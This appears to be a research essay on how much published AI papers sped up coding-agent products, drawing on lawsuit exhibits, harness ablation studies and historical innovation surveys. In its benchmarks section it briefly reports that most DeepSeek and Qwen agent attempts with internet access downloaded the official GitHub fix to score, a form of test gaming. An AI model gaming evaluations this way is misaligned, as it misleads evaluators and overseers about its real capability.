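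Leiphone doesn't name the lawsuit or the exhibit, so its readers can't easily compare the article with the court's copy. The case may be *Bartz*. MLex's *Authors seek Anthropic's sales pitches to investors in US copyright case* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs wanted investor materials from 2021 and 2022 because Anthropic's founding coincided with "the initial acts of piracy". A research plan from 2021 could have entered the case for a similar reason. The January order lists no exhibit called a roadmap, but it covers only filings that someone asked to seal.

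The roadmap could also have come from the music publishers' case against Anthropic, docket number 5:24-cv-03811. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists a motion for summary judgment from March 2026 and a hearing on 21 October, five days after Leiphone's article. Parties usually attach exhibits to such motions, so the timing fits, but the evidence is only circumstantial. Without the exhibit, we have to rely on press accounts for the roadmap's contents. Leiphone gives the comments in Chinese, so an English version taken from its article has been translated twice.

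### What the roadmap would prove

If the account is accurate, Anthropic planned to build a coding assistant and train models to use tools before ReAct, Toolformer or Reflexion appeared in 2022 and 2023, so it can't have taken the goal from those papers. The account is stronger evidence than Anthropic's product dates, because outsiders usually have to guess when a company first wanted to build something.

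The roadmap doesn't show that Anthropic knew how to reach the goal. Its question about whether learning through tools would beat learning from examples suggests that it didn't know at the time. Claude Code came out in 2025, more than three years later, and published research could have helped at any point in between. Suppose a lab adopts a goal in 2021 and would have found a working method on its own in March 2024, but a paper lets it find one in September 2023. The paper saved the lab six months, even though the lab had the goal first.

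The roadmap would also not rule out earlier publications as an influence on Anthropic. World of Bits, a paper on web agents, appeared in 2017. GitHub released a preview of its Copilot programming assistant in June 2021, and in July OpenAI posted a paper on Codex, the model behind Copilot (it shares a name with today's agent product). Kaplan, McCandlish and Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, were among its authors. They probably brought some of their interest in coding assistants with them, so the publication itself may have had little further influence, as with WebGPT at OpenAI.

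Leiphone goes further and treats the roadmap as the source of almost everything Anthropic has since released, including long context windows and the Model Context Protocol. This has the same weakness as picking a matching paper after a product launch. The roadmap covered model size, data, long context, tool use, interpretability, safety and work with governments, so most successful AI products would match some part of it. Leiphone itself mentions online commenters who thought such views were not unusual among leading researchers. To test how well the roadmap predicted Anthropic's work, someone would have to list all its proposals, then count those the company dropped and the important products the roadmap left out.

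Even a close match wouldn't show that Claude Code came from the roadmap. Cherny, who joined Anthropic years later, says he had no master plan when he built it. Anthropic's leaders could have wanted a coding assistant since 2021, and the version that succeeded could still have come from an employee's experiment. An outsider would need evidence connecting the roadmap to the product, just as they would for a published paper.

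The roadmap still helps in estimating acceleration, because it is evidence that Anthropic would have tried to build tool-using models without the papers of 2022 and 2023. If those papers saved Anthropic time, it is therefore more likely that their methods and results did so than the basic idea of giving a model tools.

### *Musk v. Altman* and trade-secret suits

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has made many of OpenAI's internal messages public. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces two exchanges from the case. Musk and Greg Brockman discuss names for the new company in 2015, and Altman tells the board in October 2022 that he wants to release a small open model. Neither exchange concerns the design of an agent. By its own count, the newsletter has published more than 65 documents from the case that involve Musk, so these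 two exchanges are weak evidence of what the full set of exhibits contains.

Altman's email does show how an internal document could help with the question of acceleration. He wanted to release the model soon, "before Stability [AI] or someone else does", so he was estimating at the time what would happen if OpenAI waited. If an employee wrote in a similar email that their team had planned an agent feature for the following spring but could now finish it by Christmas because of a new paper, that would be better evidence than anything a company is likely to publish.

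Trade-secret suits may be a more promising place to look for the origin of a design. In these suits, a company accuses another company or a former employee of taking confidential information. An accused company can defend itself by showing that the information was already public or that it developed the design independently. This gives it an unusual incentive to say which papers its engineers read and to produce dated notes that prove it.

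The same incentive makes some of this evidence unreliable. A lawyer can search for a similar paper after the suit begins, even if no engineer had seen it when designing the product. An engineer's message from before the dispute that links to the paper and proposes building from it would be much more convincing. Such a message may never become public, because companies often settle before trial and judges can seal technical exhibits. In *Bartz*, the judge granted all the remaining requests to seal material from discovery disputes, but said she could reconsider if the settlement failed.

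## How much capability did a published method add to a product?

Source code can show that a product contains a published method, and an engineer's note might even name the paper, but the product could still work just as well without it. Researchers check this with an ablation, in which only the method changes and the tasks stay the same:

gain = score with the method − score without it

### What outsiders can remove

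Outsiders can often run ablations on the harness of a closed product. Anyone can edit Codex's public code, switch off some of Claude Code's tools, or pay for access to a closed model and run it in a different harness. But outsiders can't run ablations on the model's training. If OpenAI had trained a model with a method like STaR, measuring the method's effect would require retraining the model without it, using OpenAI's data, code and computing power.

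Removing a method from the harness therefore does not measure its contribution once the model has been trained to use it. Suppose a paper recommends telling a model to write a plan before it acts, and a developer later trains its model on thousands of runs that begin with a plan. Deleting the instruction from the harness would change little, because the model would plan anyway. An outsider might conclude that planning adds nothing, even though the product depends on it. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with a removable planning component, and they specify that they measured the effect of that component, not of planning in general.

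Testing a model without a tool can also overstate how much the tool added. A model that always trained with the tool may do badly in that test, even though it would have learned to manage if its developer had trained it without the tool.

### SWE-agent's interface

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) published one of the clearest ablations of an agent harness in *SWE-agent*. They argued that language models, like people, need software designed for them, and they gave GPT-4 Turbo special commands for searching, viewing and editing code. They then changed one part of this interface at a time and ran the agent on 300 software issues.

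| Change to the interface | Issues solved | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | 7.7 |
| Whole files shown, instead of 100 lines at a time | 12.7% | 5.3 |
| Full history kept, instead of shortening old results | 15.0% | 3.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | 2.3 |
| No worked demonstration | 16.3% | 1.7 |

The size of a gain depends on what the method is compared with. SWE-agent solved 18.0% of the issues with its own search design, 15.7% with no search commands, and 12.0% with a search tool that showed results one by one, as many code editors do. It did worst with that tool because it tended to look through every match. The search design therefore added 2.3 points over no special search and 6.0 over the one-by-one tool. The whole interface added 7.0 points over an agent that had only an ordinary command line and a demonstration, and 10.7 over one without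 the demonstration.

Some of these differences are also small. The 2.3-point difference for search is seven issues out of 300, and a second run of the same agent could easily have differed by a few issues.

### Why separate gains don't add up

The five losses in the table sum to 20.0 points, yet the agent with just a command line and no demonstration was only 10.7 points worse than the full system. The components interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. For two components, A and B:

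interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

SWE-agent's edit command replaces a range of numbered lines, and its file viewer supplies the line numbers and then displays the result. Removing either one makes the other less useful, so the two ablations measure some of the same loss, and adding their results counts that loss twice. If the viewer and the edit command had come from different papers, much of the same gain could reasonably be credited to either paper.

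Two components can also do the same job. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested Claude Code on 45 difficult software tasks, first without its file-editing tools and then, with those restored, without its command line. Claude Opus 5 came within one task of its usual score both times. Without either component, the model would presumably have no way to change a file and would fail nearly everything, so an outsider can't estimate their combined value by adding up the separate losses.

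### The same method with a better model

Mini-SWE-Agent, a later release from the SWE-agent team, drops the special commands and gives the model only a command line. SWE-bench's website reports that it scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in July 2025, and Mini-SWE-Agent's *The 100 line AI agent that solves GitHub issues & more* reports 74% with Gemini 3 Pro. The original SWE-agent, using GPT-4 Turbo, solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench in 2024. The scores aren't directly comparable because the test sets differ, but newer models need much less help from an interface than GPT-4 Turbo did.

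A fair test of whether a specialised harness helps a model is to run the same model in that harness and in a general-purpose one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison as part of a project that ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised harness SWE-agent beat the general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a test of reproducing scientific papers, a specialised harness did better in 9 of 12. These results don't show which of the specialised harnesses' many design choices helped, and part of the margin may come from weaknesses in the general-purpose harness.

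Liu and Han's more recent comparison found almost no difference between Claude Code, a large commercial harness, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal one. Across four models and up to 445 tasks, Claude Code was 0.2 points ahead on average, with a 90% interval from 0.9 behind to 1.2 ahead. Liu and Han also repeated runs without changing anything, which most earlier studies hadn't done. On the 45 difficult tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same harness.

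Liu and Han also replaced Claude Code with a release from a year earlier, and Opus 5 again came within one task of its usual score. The features Anthropic added to the harness in that year, whether from papers or elsewhere, made no visible difference on this test. But with only 45 tasks, Liu and Han estimate that they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, so the test could have missed a useful improvement.

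METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result on other tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a simple loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a harness in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. To estimate the uncertainty, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat the simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR notes that it used the ordinary GPT-5, and that GPT-5-Codex might use Codex better.

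METR measured what Claude Code adds to a simple agent loop, which METR calls ReAct. This doesn't test the ReAct method itself, because Claude Code's main agent also alternates between acting and reading the result. Testing the method would require a comparison with an agent that has no such loop.

Averages can hide large effects for particular models. Liu and Han found that with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two, apparently because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than Mini-SWE-Agent on the difficult tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that on a test of command-line work, Claude beat GPT in one harness and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points.

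Fan and colleagues found that some of this variation depended on the strength of the model. A written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks, because it kept them working long enough to attempt an edit. Stronger models did about as well without the plan, but it saved money by cutting unnecessary checks. The size of a gain can also depend on how much context the model is allowed. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) shortened old tool results and added prompts for stalled work, which raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. But she limited the model to about 20,000 tokens of context, and Fan and colleagues found that managing context helps less as the limit rises. A large, genuine gain reported in a paper can therefore mostly disappear in a product with a newer model and a larger context limit.

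### The "think" tool

Anthropic's test of the "think" tool is one of the few cases where a developer has published the gain from a single addition. The tool "does nothing at all" (Willison, 2025), so any benefit comes from the reasoning the model writes down when it calls the tool. Anthropic tested it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-bench's customer-service tasks.

On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 0.370 to 0.570 with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about airline policy. The tool alone beat the baseline by much less, and Anthropic didn't report results for the prompt without the tool, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain depended on the tool. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 0.783 to 0.812. On SWE-bench, Anthropic measured an average improvement of 1.6%.

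Anthropic has since improved extended thinking, its built-in reasoning feature, and added a note recommending it over the tool in most cases. The gain from the separate tool has probably shrunk, although pausing to reason may be more useful than before. Claude Code didn't use the tool when Cherny discussed it in 2025, so the tool added no capability to that product then, regardless of its results on τ-bench.

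### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A harness can still matter a lot for a very capable model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an agent must work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares the model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets any model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compact long conversations.

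| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, a gap of 37 points. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra did better in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness.

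The gap doesn't show that a published method caused the improvement. The Provider Adapter harness changes at least two things at once, and ARC Prize doesn't trace either to a paper. Outsiders can measure what OpenAI's features add, but they can't identify the methods behind them because they can't read the preserved reasoning.

Training further complicates the comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and that OpenAI trains its models to work with them. The Standard harness therefore removes features these models were trained to work with. The gap shows how much the models now depend on those features, which may be more than the features would add to a model trained without them.

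### Benchmarks and real use

An agent can raise its score in ways that would be useless to a customer. When Liu and Han first allowed internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the official fix from GitHub, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off the network. Researchers who added a web-search tool without noticing this would have credited the tool with a large gain in programming ability. Kapoor and colleagues had to drop a τ-bench harness because its worked examples included questions from the test.

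Scores also leave out things that matter to users. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card, which can score zero, the same as giving no answer. Costs can also differ greatly. Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task when running GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode. A method that cut an agent's cost to a third could determine whether a company sells the agent at all, without raising its score.

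Benchmarks can underestimate a harness too. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress in AI programming during 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than better models. METR's comparison is evidence against this claim, but METR points out that people usually check on these products as they work, while its tests run without anyone present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a test by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. If a feature mainly makes it easier for a person to correct the agent, METR's tests would miss most of its value.

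### What it would take to credit one paper

To measure how much one paper's idea improved a product, a developer would need to build the version it would have shipped without the idea and compare the two. Just removing the feature would exaggerate the gain, because engineers would normally have built something else in its place. If the idea had also shaped training, the developer would have to train a second model. Large companies run some experiments of this kind, such as Anthropic's internal study of book data, but they seldom publish the results.

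The developer would then need to test the idea with and without the other components that might interact with it. Five components that can each be on or off make 2⁵ = 32 versions. Running each version ten times to average out chance would take 320 benchmark runs for a single model. For a simpler comparison of whole harnesses, *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out how to divide the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. The developer would also need tasks that resemble what customers ask for, and would have to use the model that was in the product at the time, since a later model could give a different result.

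All this would measure the gain from the idea as the product implements it. Crediting the paper also requires evidence that the developer got the idea from it, and a way to separate the paper's contribution from the engineers' own improvements. If the developer still had a working copy of the method as published, it could test that in the product too. The difference in performance between the two versions would show how much the engineers had added.

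## How well have earlier studies traced research into products?

Governments and economists have traced research into products since the 1960s, sometimes with access to staff and files that outsiders don't get at AI companies. Their answers depended heavily on how far back they looked and what they counted. Few asked how much later a product would have arrived without the research.

### Project Hindsight

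In the mid-1960s the US Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research spending, about $10 billion between 1945 and 1963, had improved its weapons. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) describes how teams of government scientists and engineers studied 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a navigation satellite. They looked for parts that used knowledge not used in the previous model. They asked each part's developers where the idea came from, then followed the people and documents named until they reached the originators.

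The teams counted "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. They documented 710 events and classified 91% as technology and 9% as science. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in a 1967 article in *Science* that only 0.3% of all events, or about two, were undirected science, meaning research done to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem.

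About 41% of the events for the Lance missile took place after development had started, as did about 60% of those for Minuteman II. So a company can start a project before a paper appears and still need what the paper contains, as Anthropic might have after writing its 2021 roadmap. The teams also found that ideas moved largely through personal contact, which leaves few traces for outsiders to find.

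The project failed at one of its main tasks, putting a value on each piece of research. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering explains that a transistor would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had stayed large and unreliable. The teams therefore gave every event equal weight, and the planned index of research value never appeared. SWE-agent's file viewer and edit command present the same difficulty, because much of the gain depended on having both.

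### TRACES and the length of the window

The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) from the IIT Research Institute. The study covers magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for studying reactive molecules). The researchers concluded that all five originated in "nonmission" research, which scientists had done without a particular application in mind. About 70% of the events they charted were nonmission research.

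| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 20 military systems | Five innovations, mostly civilian |
| What the researchers traced | Improvements on an earlier model | The full background of something new |
| Earliest events | Mostly after 1945, with some science from 1935 | 1850s |
| How they sorted events | Mainly by the content of the work | By the purpose of the work |
| Main result | 9% science | About 70% nonmission research |

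The Hindsight window excluded a lot of science, including work by Newton and Maxwell that contributed to the missiles. Development of Hound Dog, one missile in the sample, began in 1956, only 11 years after the usual cut-off. But in the project's own data, some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest drew on nineteenth-century theory or came from experiment and invention.

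The TRACES data allow a rough estimate of the window's effect. About 70% of the nonmission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events in research aimed at an application. If we exclude everything older than 20 years and assume that development work came at least as late as the applied research, the nonmission share of events falls from 70% to about half. A ten-year window gives roughly the same result. The window therefore explains only part of the gap between 70% and 9%.

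Much of the remaining difference between Hindsight and TRACES probably comes from their definitions and choice of products. The Hindsight teams classed the first demonstration of a new principle for performing a function as technology. The TRACES researchers could class the same work as nonmission research if the scientist had no application in mind. The Hindsight teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, so they left out any science the predecessor already used. The choice of products matters because an improved torpedo will nearly always seem to owe more to engineering than the first electron microscope does.

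The time window and the definition of a contribution would also decide the result for an agent product. Someone comparing this year's Claude Code with last year's would mostly find engineering changes and user requests, but would find a great deal of university research on neural networks and reinforcement learning by going back 40 years from the first language model that could use a browser. A claim that research papers account for some percentage of a product means little without both the window and the definition.

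Both studies also worked backwards from successes, so neither could show how often research led nowhere or what engineers would have done without a particular result. Looser histories have the same limitation. The National Academies trace the time-shared minicomputers of the 1970s to research in the 1960s under Project MAC, a government-funded programme, and an earlier system at MIT. Their account of the idea's origin is persuasive, but it doesn't show how long manufacturers would have taken to develop time-sharing themselves. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) applied the Hindsight approach to four newer weapons, including the Abrams tank and the Javelin missile, mainly to learn what had made their development succeed.

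### Asking companies about delay

For his 1991 paper, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about the products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985. They estimated what share the firms could not have developed without substantial delay if there had been no academic research within 15 years of the innovation.

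In Mansfield's first survey, executives said that about 11% of new products and 9% of new processes depended on academic research, and that it had given very substantial help with another 8% of products. The share of products that depended on it ranged from 27% in the drug industry to 1% in oil. When Mansfield repeated the survey for 1986 to 1994, the overall shares rose to 15% of products and 11% of processes.

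This is much closer to the question of acceleration than a count of events or citations, but the figures are only as reliable as the executives' guesses about what would have happened without the academic research. An executive may not know where the engineers got an idea, especially if it reached them through a supplier or a new employee. People also tend to remember their own company's work better than what they read. Both errors would make academic research look less important than it was. A firm that wants to stay on good terms with universities, or thinks the government should pay for more research, has a reason to overstate its importance.

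Mansfield also asked what would have happened without any recent academic research, so the 11% can't be divided among individual papers. Suppose five university groups each publish a method that would let a company build some product. The company's research director could truthfully say that the product depended on academic research, even though losing any one of the five papers would have caused no delay.

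In 1994 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed managers of industrial R&D. *Links and Impacts* (2002), by Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, covers answers from more than 1,200 laboratories in American manufacturing. About a third of the managers said that research from universities and government laboratories had suggested new projects, and slightly more said it had helped complete existing ones. Customers were a far more common source of new projects. Around 41% of the managers rated publications as at least moderately important to a recent major project. Fewer gave that rating to informal conversations, conferences or consulting, and far fewer gave it to licences.

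The Carnegie Mellon answers are useful for deciding where to look. If AI companies resemble those manufacturers, papers matter, but so do unrecorded conversations, and many projects start with customers. This fits what Claude Code's developers say about hooks. But the managers rated how important a source was, not how much time it saved, and many worked on products that took years to design. An agent team that can ship a change in a day may use research very differently.

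### What patents cite

US patents cite earlier patents and publications, including scientific papers, so researchers can trace links across millions of inventions without interviewing anyone. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones did this for 4.8 million US patents in *The dual frontier* (2017). They counted a patent as connected to a paper if it cited the paper directly or through a chain of other patents. About 61% of the patents were connected to at least one paper.

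A chain of patent citations can connect a paper to a product very loosely, since it may pass through several inventions whose developers never read the paper. Even a direct citation may come from a lawyer describing the state of the field or from the patent examiner. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, add that citation records are often incomplete and that authors favor their own work when citing.

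In *Lens or Prism?* (2013), Cohen and Michael Roach checked patent citations against the Carnegie Mellon survey. Managers' reports of using public research matched citations to papers and other non-patent documents more closely than they matched citations to patents. But these citations missed much of what firms learned through private channels such as research contracts, and understated the use of basic research.

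Coverage would be worse for agent products. A company may keep a training method secret rather than patent it. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, by which time the product may have changed completely. A patent can also describe something its owner never shipped. If an OpenAI patent on tool calling cited a paper, that would be decent evidence that someone involved in the application knew the paper, but researchers would still have to show that Codex or ChatGPT used the patented design.

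### When access changes for outside reasons

Researchers can get closer to establishing cause and effect when something unrelated to an idea's value changes who can use it. This is called a natural experiment because events create groups that resemble the treated and untreated groups in a planned experiment.

The company Celera sequenced some human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and restricted use of its data by contract until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In a 2013 paper, Heidi Williams compared these genes with others that were public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions, which lasted two years at most, reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by roughly 20% to 30%.

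Gene patents gave a different result. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in applications that failed. They also used differences in how often examiners approve applications, which are unrelated to how promising a gene is. They found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. The two results are compatible, partly because a patent has to disclose the invention, whereas Celera's contracts limited access to the data itself.

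DuPont controlled the rights to two widely used methods of genetically engineering mice, and in 1998 and 1999 it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to make them easier for academic scientists to use. *Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray and colleagues, found that research building on mice made with these methods then increased relative to research on other engineered mice. Much of the increase came from scientists new to these mice and from new lines of research.

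Daniel Gross studied the secrecy orders that the US patent office put on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War. The office lifted most of the orders together when the war ended. Gross found that the orders hindered both commercial use of the inventions and later work that built on them.

These studies are good evidence that access to knowledge can affect what other people develop. But they estimate average effects over hundreds or thousands of genes, mice and patents, so we can infer little from them about any single one. They also measure the amount of follow-on work more often than how soon a given product arrived.

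The exposure of Claude Code's source in March 2026 could serve as a small natural experiment. A researcher could list the design features visible only in the leaked code, along with similar features that Anthropic had already documented. The public histories of Codex and Gemini CLI would show how many of each those products adopted before and after the leak. If adoption of the hidden features rose more than adoption of the documented ones, that would suggest the leak had an effect. However, there would be few features to count, and Anthropic's rivals may have told their engineers not to look at the code. The experiment would also test the effect of access to a competitor's code, so it wouldn't settle how much papers matter.

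For papers, we would need something that delayed some but not others for reasons unrelated to their quality. An administrative backlog at a preprint server might have this effect. We would also need many such papers and a reliable way to spot their ideas in products.

### Simultaneous discoveries

Several people often make the same discovery at about the same time. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples in 1922, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. These cases help researchers separate the effect of an idea from the effect of who published it.

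Michaël Bikard developed a way to find large numbers of discoveries that were reported in more than one paper. Scientists who regard two papers as reporting the same discovery tend to cite both at the same point in a sentence, so he searched for pairs that later authors repeatedly cited this way. In *Made in Academia* (2018), he counted how often patents cited each paper when a university team and a company team had made the same discovery. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's paper than the company's.

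The two papers in a pair report the same finding, so the usefulness of the idea can't easily explain that difference. Inventors seem to pay less attention to universities, or at least to give them less credit. This suggests that citation counts could understate the influence of university research on agent products.

Pairs can also put an upper limit on the time a paper saved. Suppose two groups independently publish the same agent method, one in March and the other in June. Without the March paper, a company could have read the June one, so the March paper gave the company a head start of at most three months. The head start could have been longer if the June group rushed its paper out because of the March one.

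*DeepSeek-R1* and the Kimi k1.5 report, posted within days of each other, may be a pair of papers that made the same discovery independently. If another company built a reasoning model from one of them, losing that paper alone would probably have delayed it only slightly. But pairs aren't a random sample of ideas. They come from discoveries that several groups were ready to make, so results from pairs will tend to understate how much time an unusual paper saves.

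### Data for a study of agent products

| Method | What a study of agents would need | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing back from the product | Dated design notes and interviews with the engineers | Companies would have to cooperate |
| Survey about delay | Private answers about specific features from the people who built them | Memory and guesswork |
| Patent citations | Patents matched to features that customers received | Secrecy and late publication |
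| Natural experiment | Many ideas, some of which became available late for unrelated reasons | Few suitable events |
| Simultaneous discoveries | Pairs of agent papers, and a record of which one each developer read | Products rarely cite papers |

A short survey may be the most practical place to start. Researchers could question the engineers who built one feature instead of asking executives about all academic research. The questions could cover which papers the engineers had read, what else they were considering, and when they would probably have shipped something equivalent without those papers. Asking several engineers separately would show how much their estimates differ. Researchers would need to define "substantial delay" for this field, since three months can span more than one model release.

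Full tracing would tell us more, but the Hindsight project shows that it requires many people to share what they know. Hundreds of people searched their files and memories to help, and the organisers used government staff partly because they expected contractors to be less open with a private study group. An AI company has little reason to give that kind of help to an academic who might conclude that the company's best feature came from someone else's paper.

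No published study appears to apply any of these methods to closed agent products. The closest work compares the output of universities and companies in natural language processing, the field that language models came from. Zhao and colleagues used software to extract the methods, tools, datasets and metrics named in 17,783 conference papers and 25,305 US patents. They measured how far apart in meaning the combined items were, treated unusual combinations as more novel, and found that universities produced more novel work, especially in patents.

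In the knowledge proximity paper mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues used similar techniques to compare academic and industrial research. They found that the two became more alike between 2000 and 2022, particularly after major technical changes, and that citations ran in both directions. A researcher could adapt this method to compare agent papers with product documentation or published harness code. It would pick up shared ideas even where developers use different words for them, which would help show whether a product uses an idea. It would help much less in showing where the idea came from, because two texts can grow more alike without either group copying the other. The data for both studies end in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT plugins.

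## Why can the evidence rarely say how much sooner a capability arrived?

Even someone with full access to a company's files could not look up when its product would have gained a capability without a given publication, because that history never happened. Estimating the date requires assumptions about how soon the company would have found the idea anyway and what else it was waiting for. A small model shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

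### An illustrative model

The model is an illustration and doesn't describe any real lab. A paper appears at year 0, and a lab that has the paper's idea needs L years to build it into a product. The product also needs other inputs, such as a strong enough language model, which are ready at year B, where B is at least L. The lab reads the paper at once, finishes the feature at year L, waits for the other inputs and releases the product at year B.

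Without the paper, the lab would find the idea at a random time, at a constant rate of r per year, and then need L years to build it. The paper brings the release forward only if the lab would have taken more than B − L years to find the idea, because otherwise it would still have finished by B.

The probability that the lab still lacks the idea after B − L years is exp(−r(B − L)), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. With a constant rate, a lab that has searched for a year without success is no closer to finding the idea than when it started. Its average further wait is therefore still 1/r years, and all of that wait delays the product. Multiplying the probability of a delay by its average length gives

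expected acceleration = exp(−r(B − L)) / r

The table uses B = 1.5 and L = 0.5.

| Rate of discovery, r | Average time to find the idea | Chance that the paper saved any time | Expected acceleration | Observed release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per year | 6 months | 14% | 0.8 months | 1.5 years |
| 1 per year | 12 months | 37% | 4.4 months | 1.5 years |
| 0.5 per year | 24 months | 61% | 14.6 months | 1.5 years |

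The largest estimate is about 18 times the smallest, but the release date is the same in all three cases, so it can't help an outsider choose between them. Proof that the lab used the paper wouldn't help either, because the lab uses it in all three. An ablation would show how much worse the product is without the idea, but not how soon the lab would have found the idea without the paper.

Also, once the lab's engineers have read the paper, nobody can observe how long they would have taken to think of the idea themselves, which would be the best evidence about r.

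### Changing the assumptions

Other groups might have published the idea instead. Suppose the lab would have found the idea at a rate r of 0.5 per year, and three rivals would each have found and published it at the same rate. The combined rate is then 2 per year. The expected acceleration falls from 14.6 months to 0.8 months, provided the lab would have read a rival's paper just as promptly.

The rate may also rise over time, because an idea becomes easier to find as models improve and more customers complain about the same failure. If r is 0.5 for the first year and 2 after that, the expected acceleration is 3.6 months.

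A paper can also change B. A lab may pay for a larger training run only after a paper gives it reason to believe the result will be worth the money. If the lab starts preparing the other inputs only when it has the idea, and they take 1.5 years, each month's delay in finding the idea delays the product by a month. The expected acceleration is then 1/r, so when r is 1 it is 12 months instead of 4.4.

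A paper can slow a lab down. Engineers might spend half a year on a published method that doesn't suit their models, and release the product later than if they had never read the paper. The formula can't represent this delay because its result is never negative.

Early gains can also compound. If a coding agent arrives four months early and makes its developer's staff 10% faster during those months, they get about 12 extra days of work done on the next product. But if the developer is waiting for new chips, the extra work may not bring that product's release forward at all.

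### How soon would someone else have found it?

Merton (1963) writes in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that the thousands of independent discoveries in the historical record suggest that discoveries become virtually inevitable.

If so, r is above zero for most ideas, but an inevitable discovery can still take five years. DeepSeek's apparently independent discovery of some of the ideas behind o1 suggests a high rate for reasoning methods in 2024, when many groups were working on them. We can't use it to estimate the rate for an idea that few people were looking for.

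### What was the product waiting for?

A project's binding constraint is the input holding up its release, and only getting that input sooner brings the release forward. In the table above, the lab with the paper is waiting for a stronger model, so an even earlier paper wouldn't have helped it release sooner.

Different readers of the same paper can face different constraints. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examines how other groups came to build models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they seemed to lack the insight that such models were very useful and improved predictably with size.

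*Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) ranks access to computing power as the largest obstacle for smaller groups, followed by expertise in training large models. EleutherAI, an independent collective, built GPT-NeoX-20B with free computing power from the company CoreWeave. The GPT-3 paper could therefore have saved Google months without helping a group that lacked computing power build a model any sooner.

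Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This is one of the few explicit estimates of acceleration in AI, but he couldn't separate the paper's effect from the effects of inside knowledge and later publicity. He thinks OpenAI finished training GPT-3 around October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared, and suspects news sometimes passes between labs before publication.

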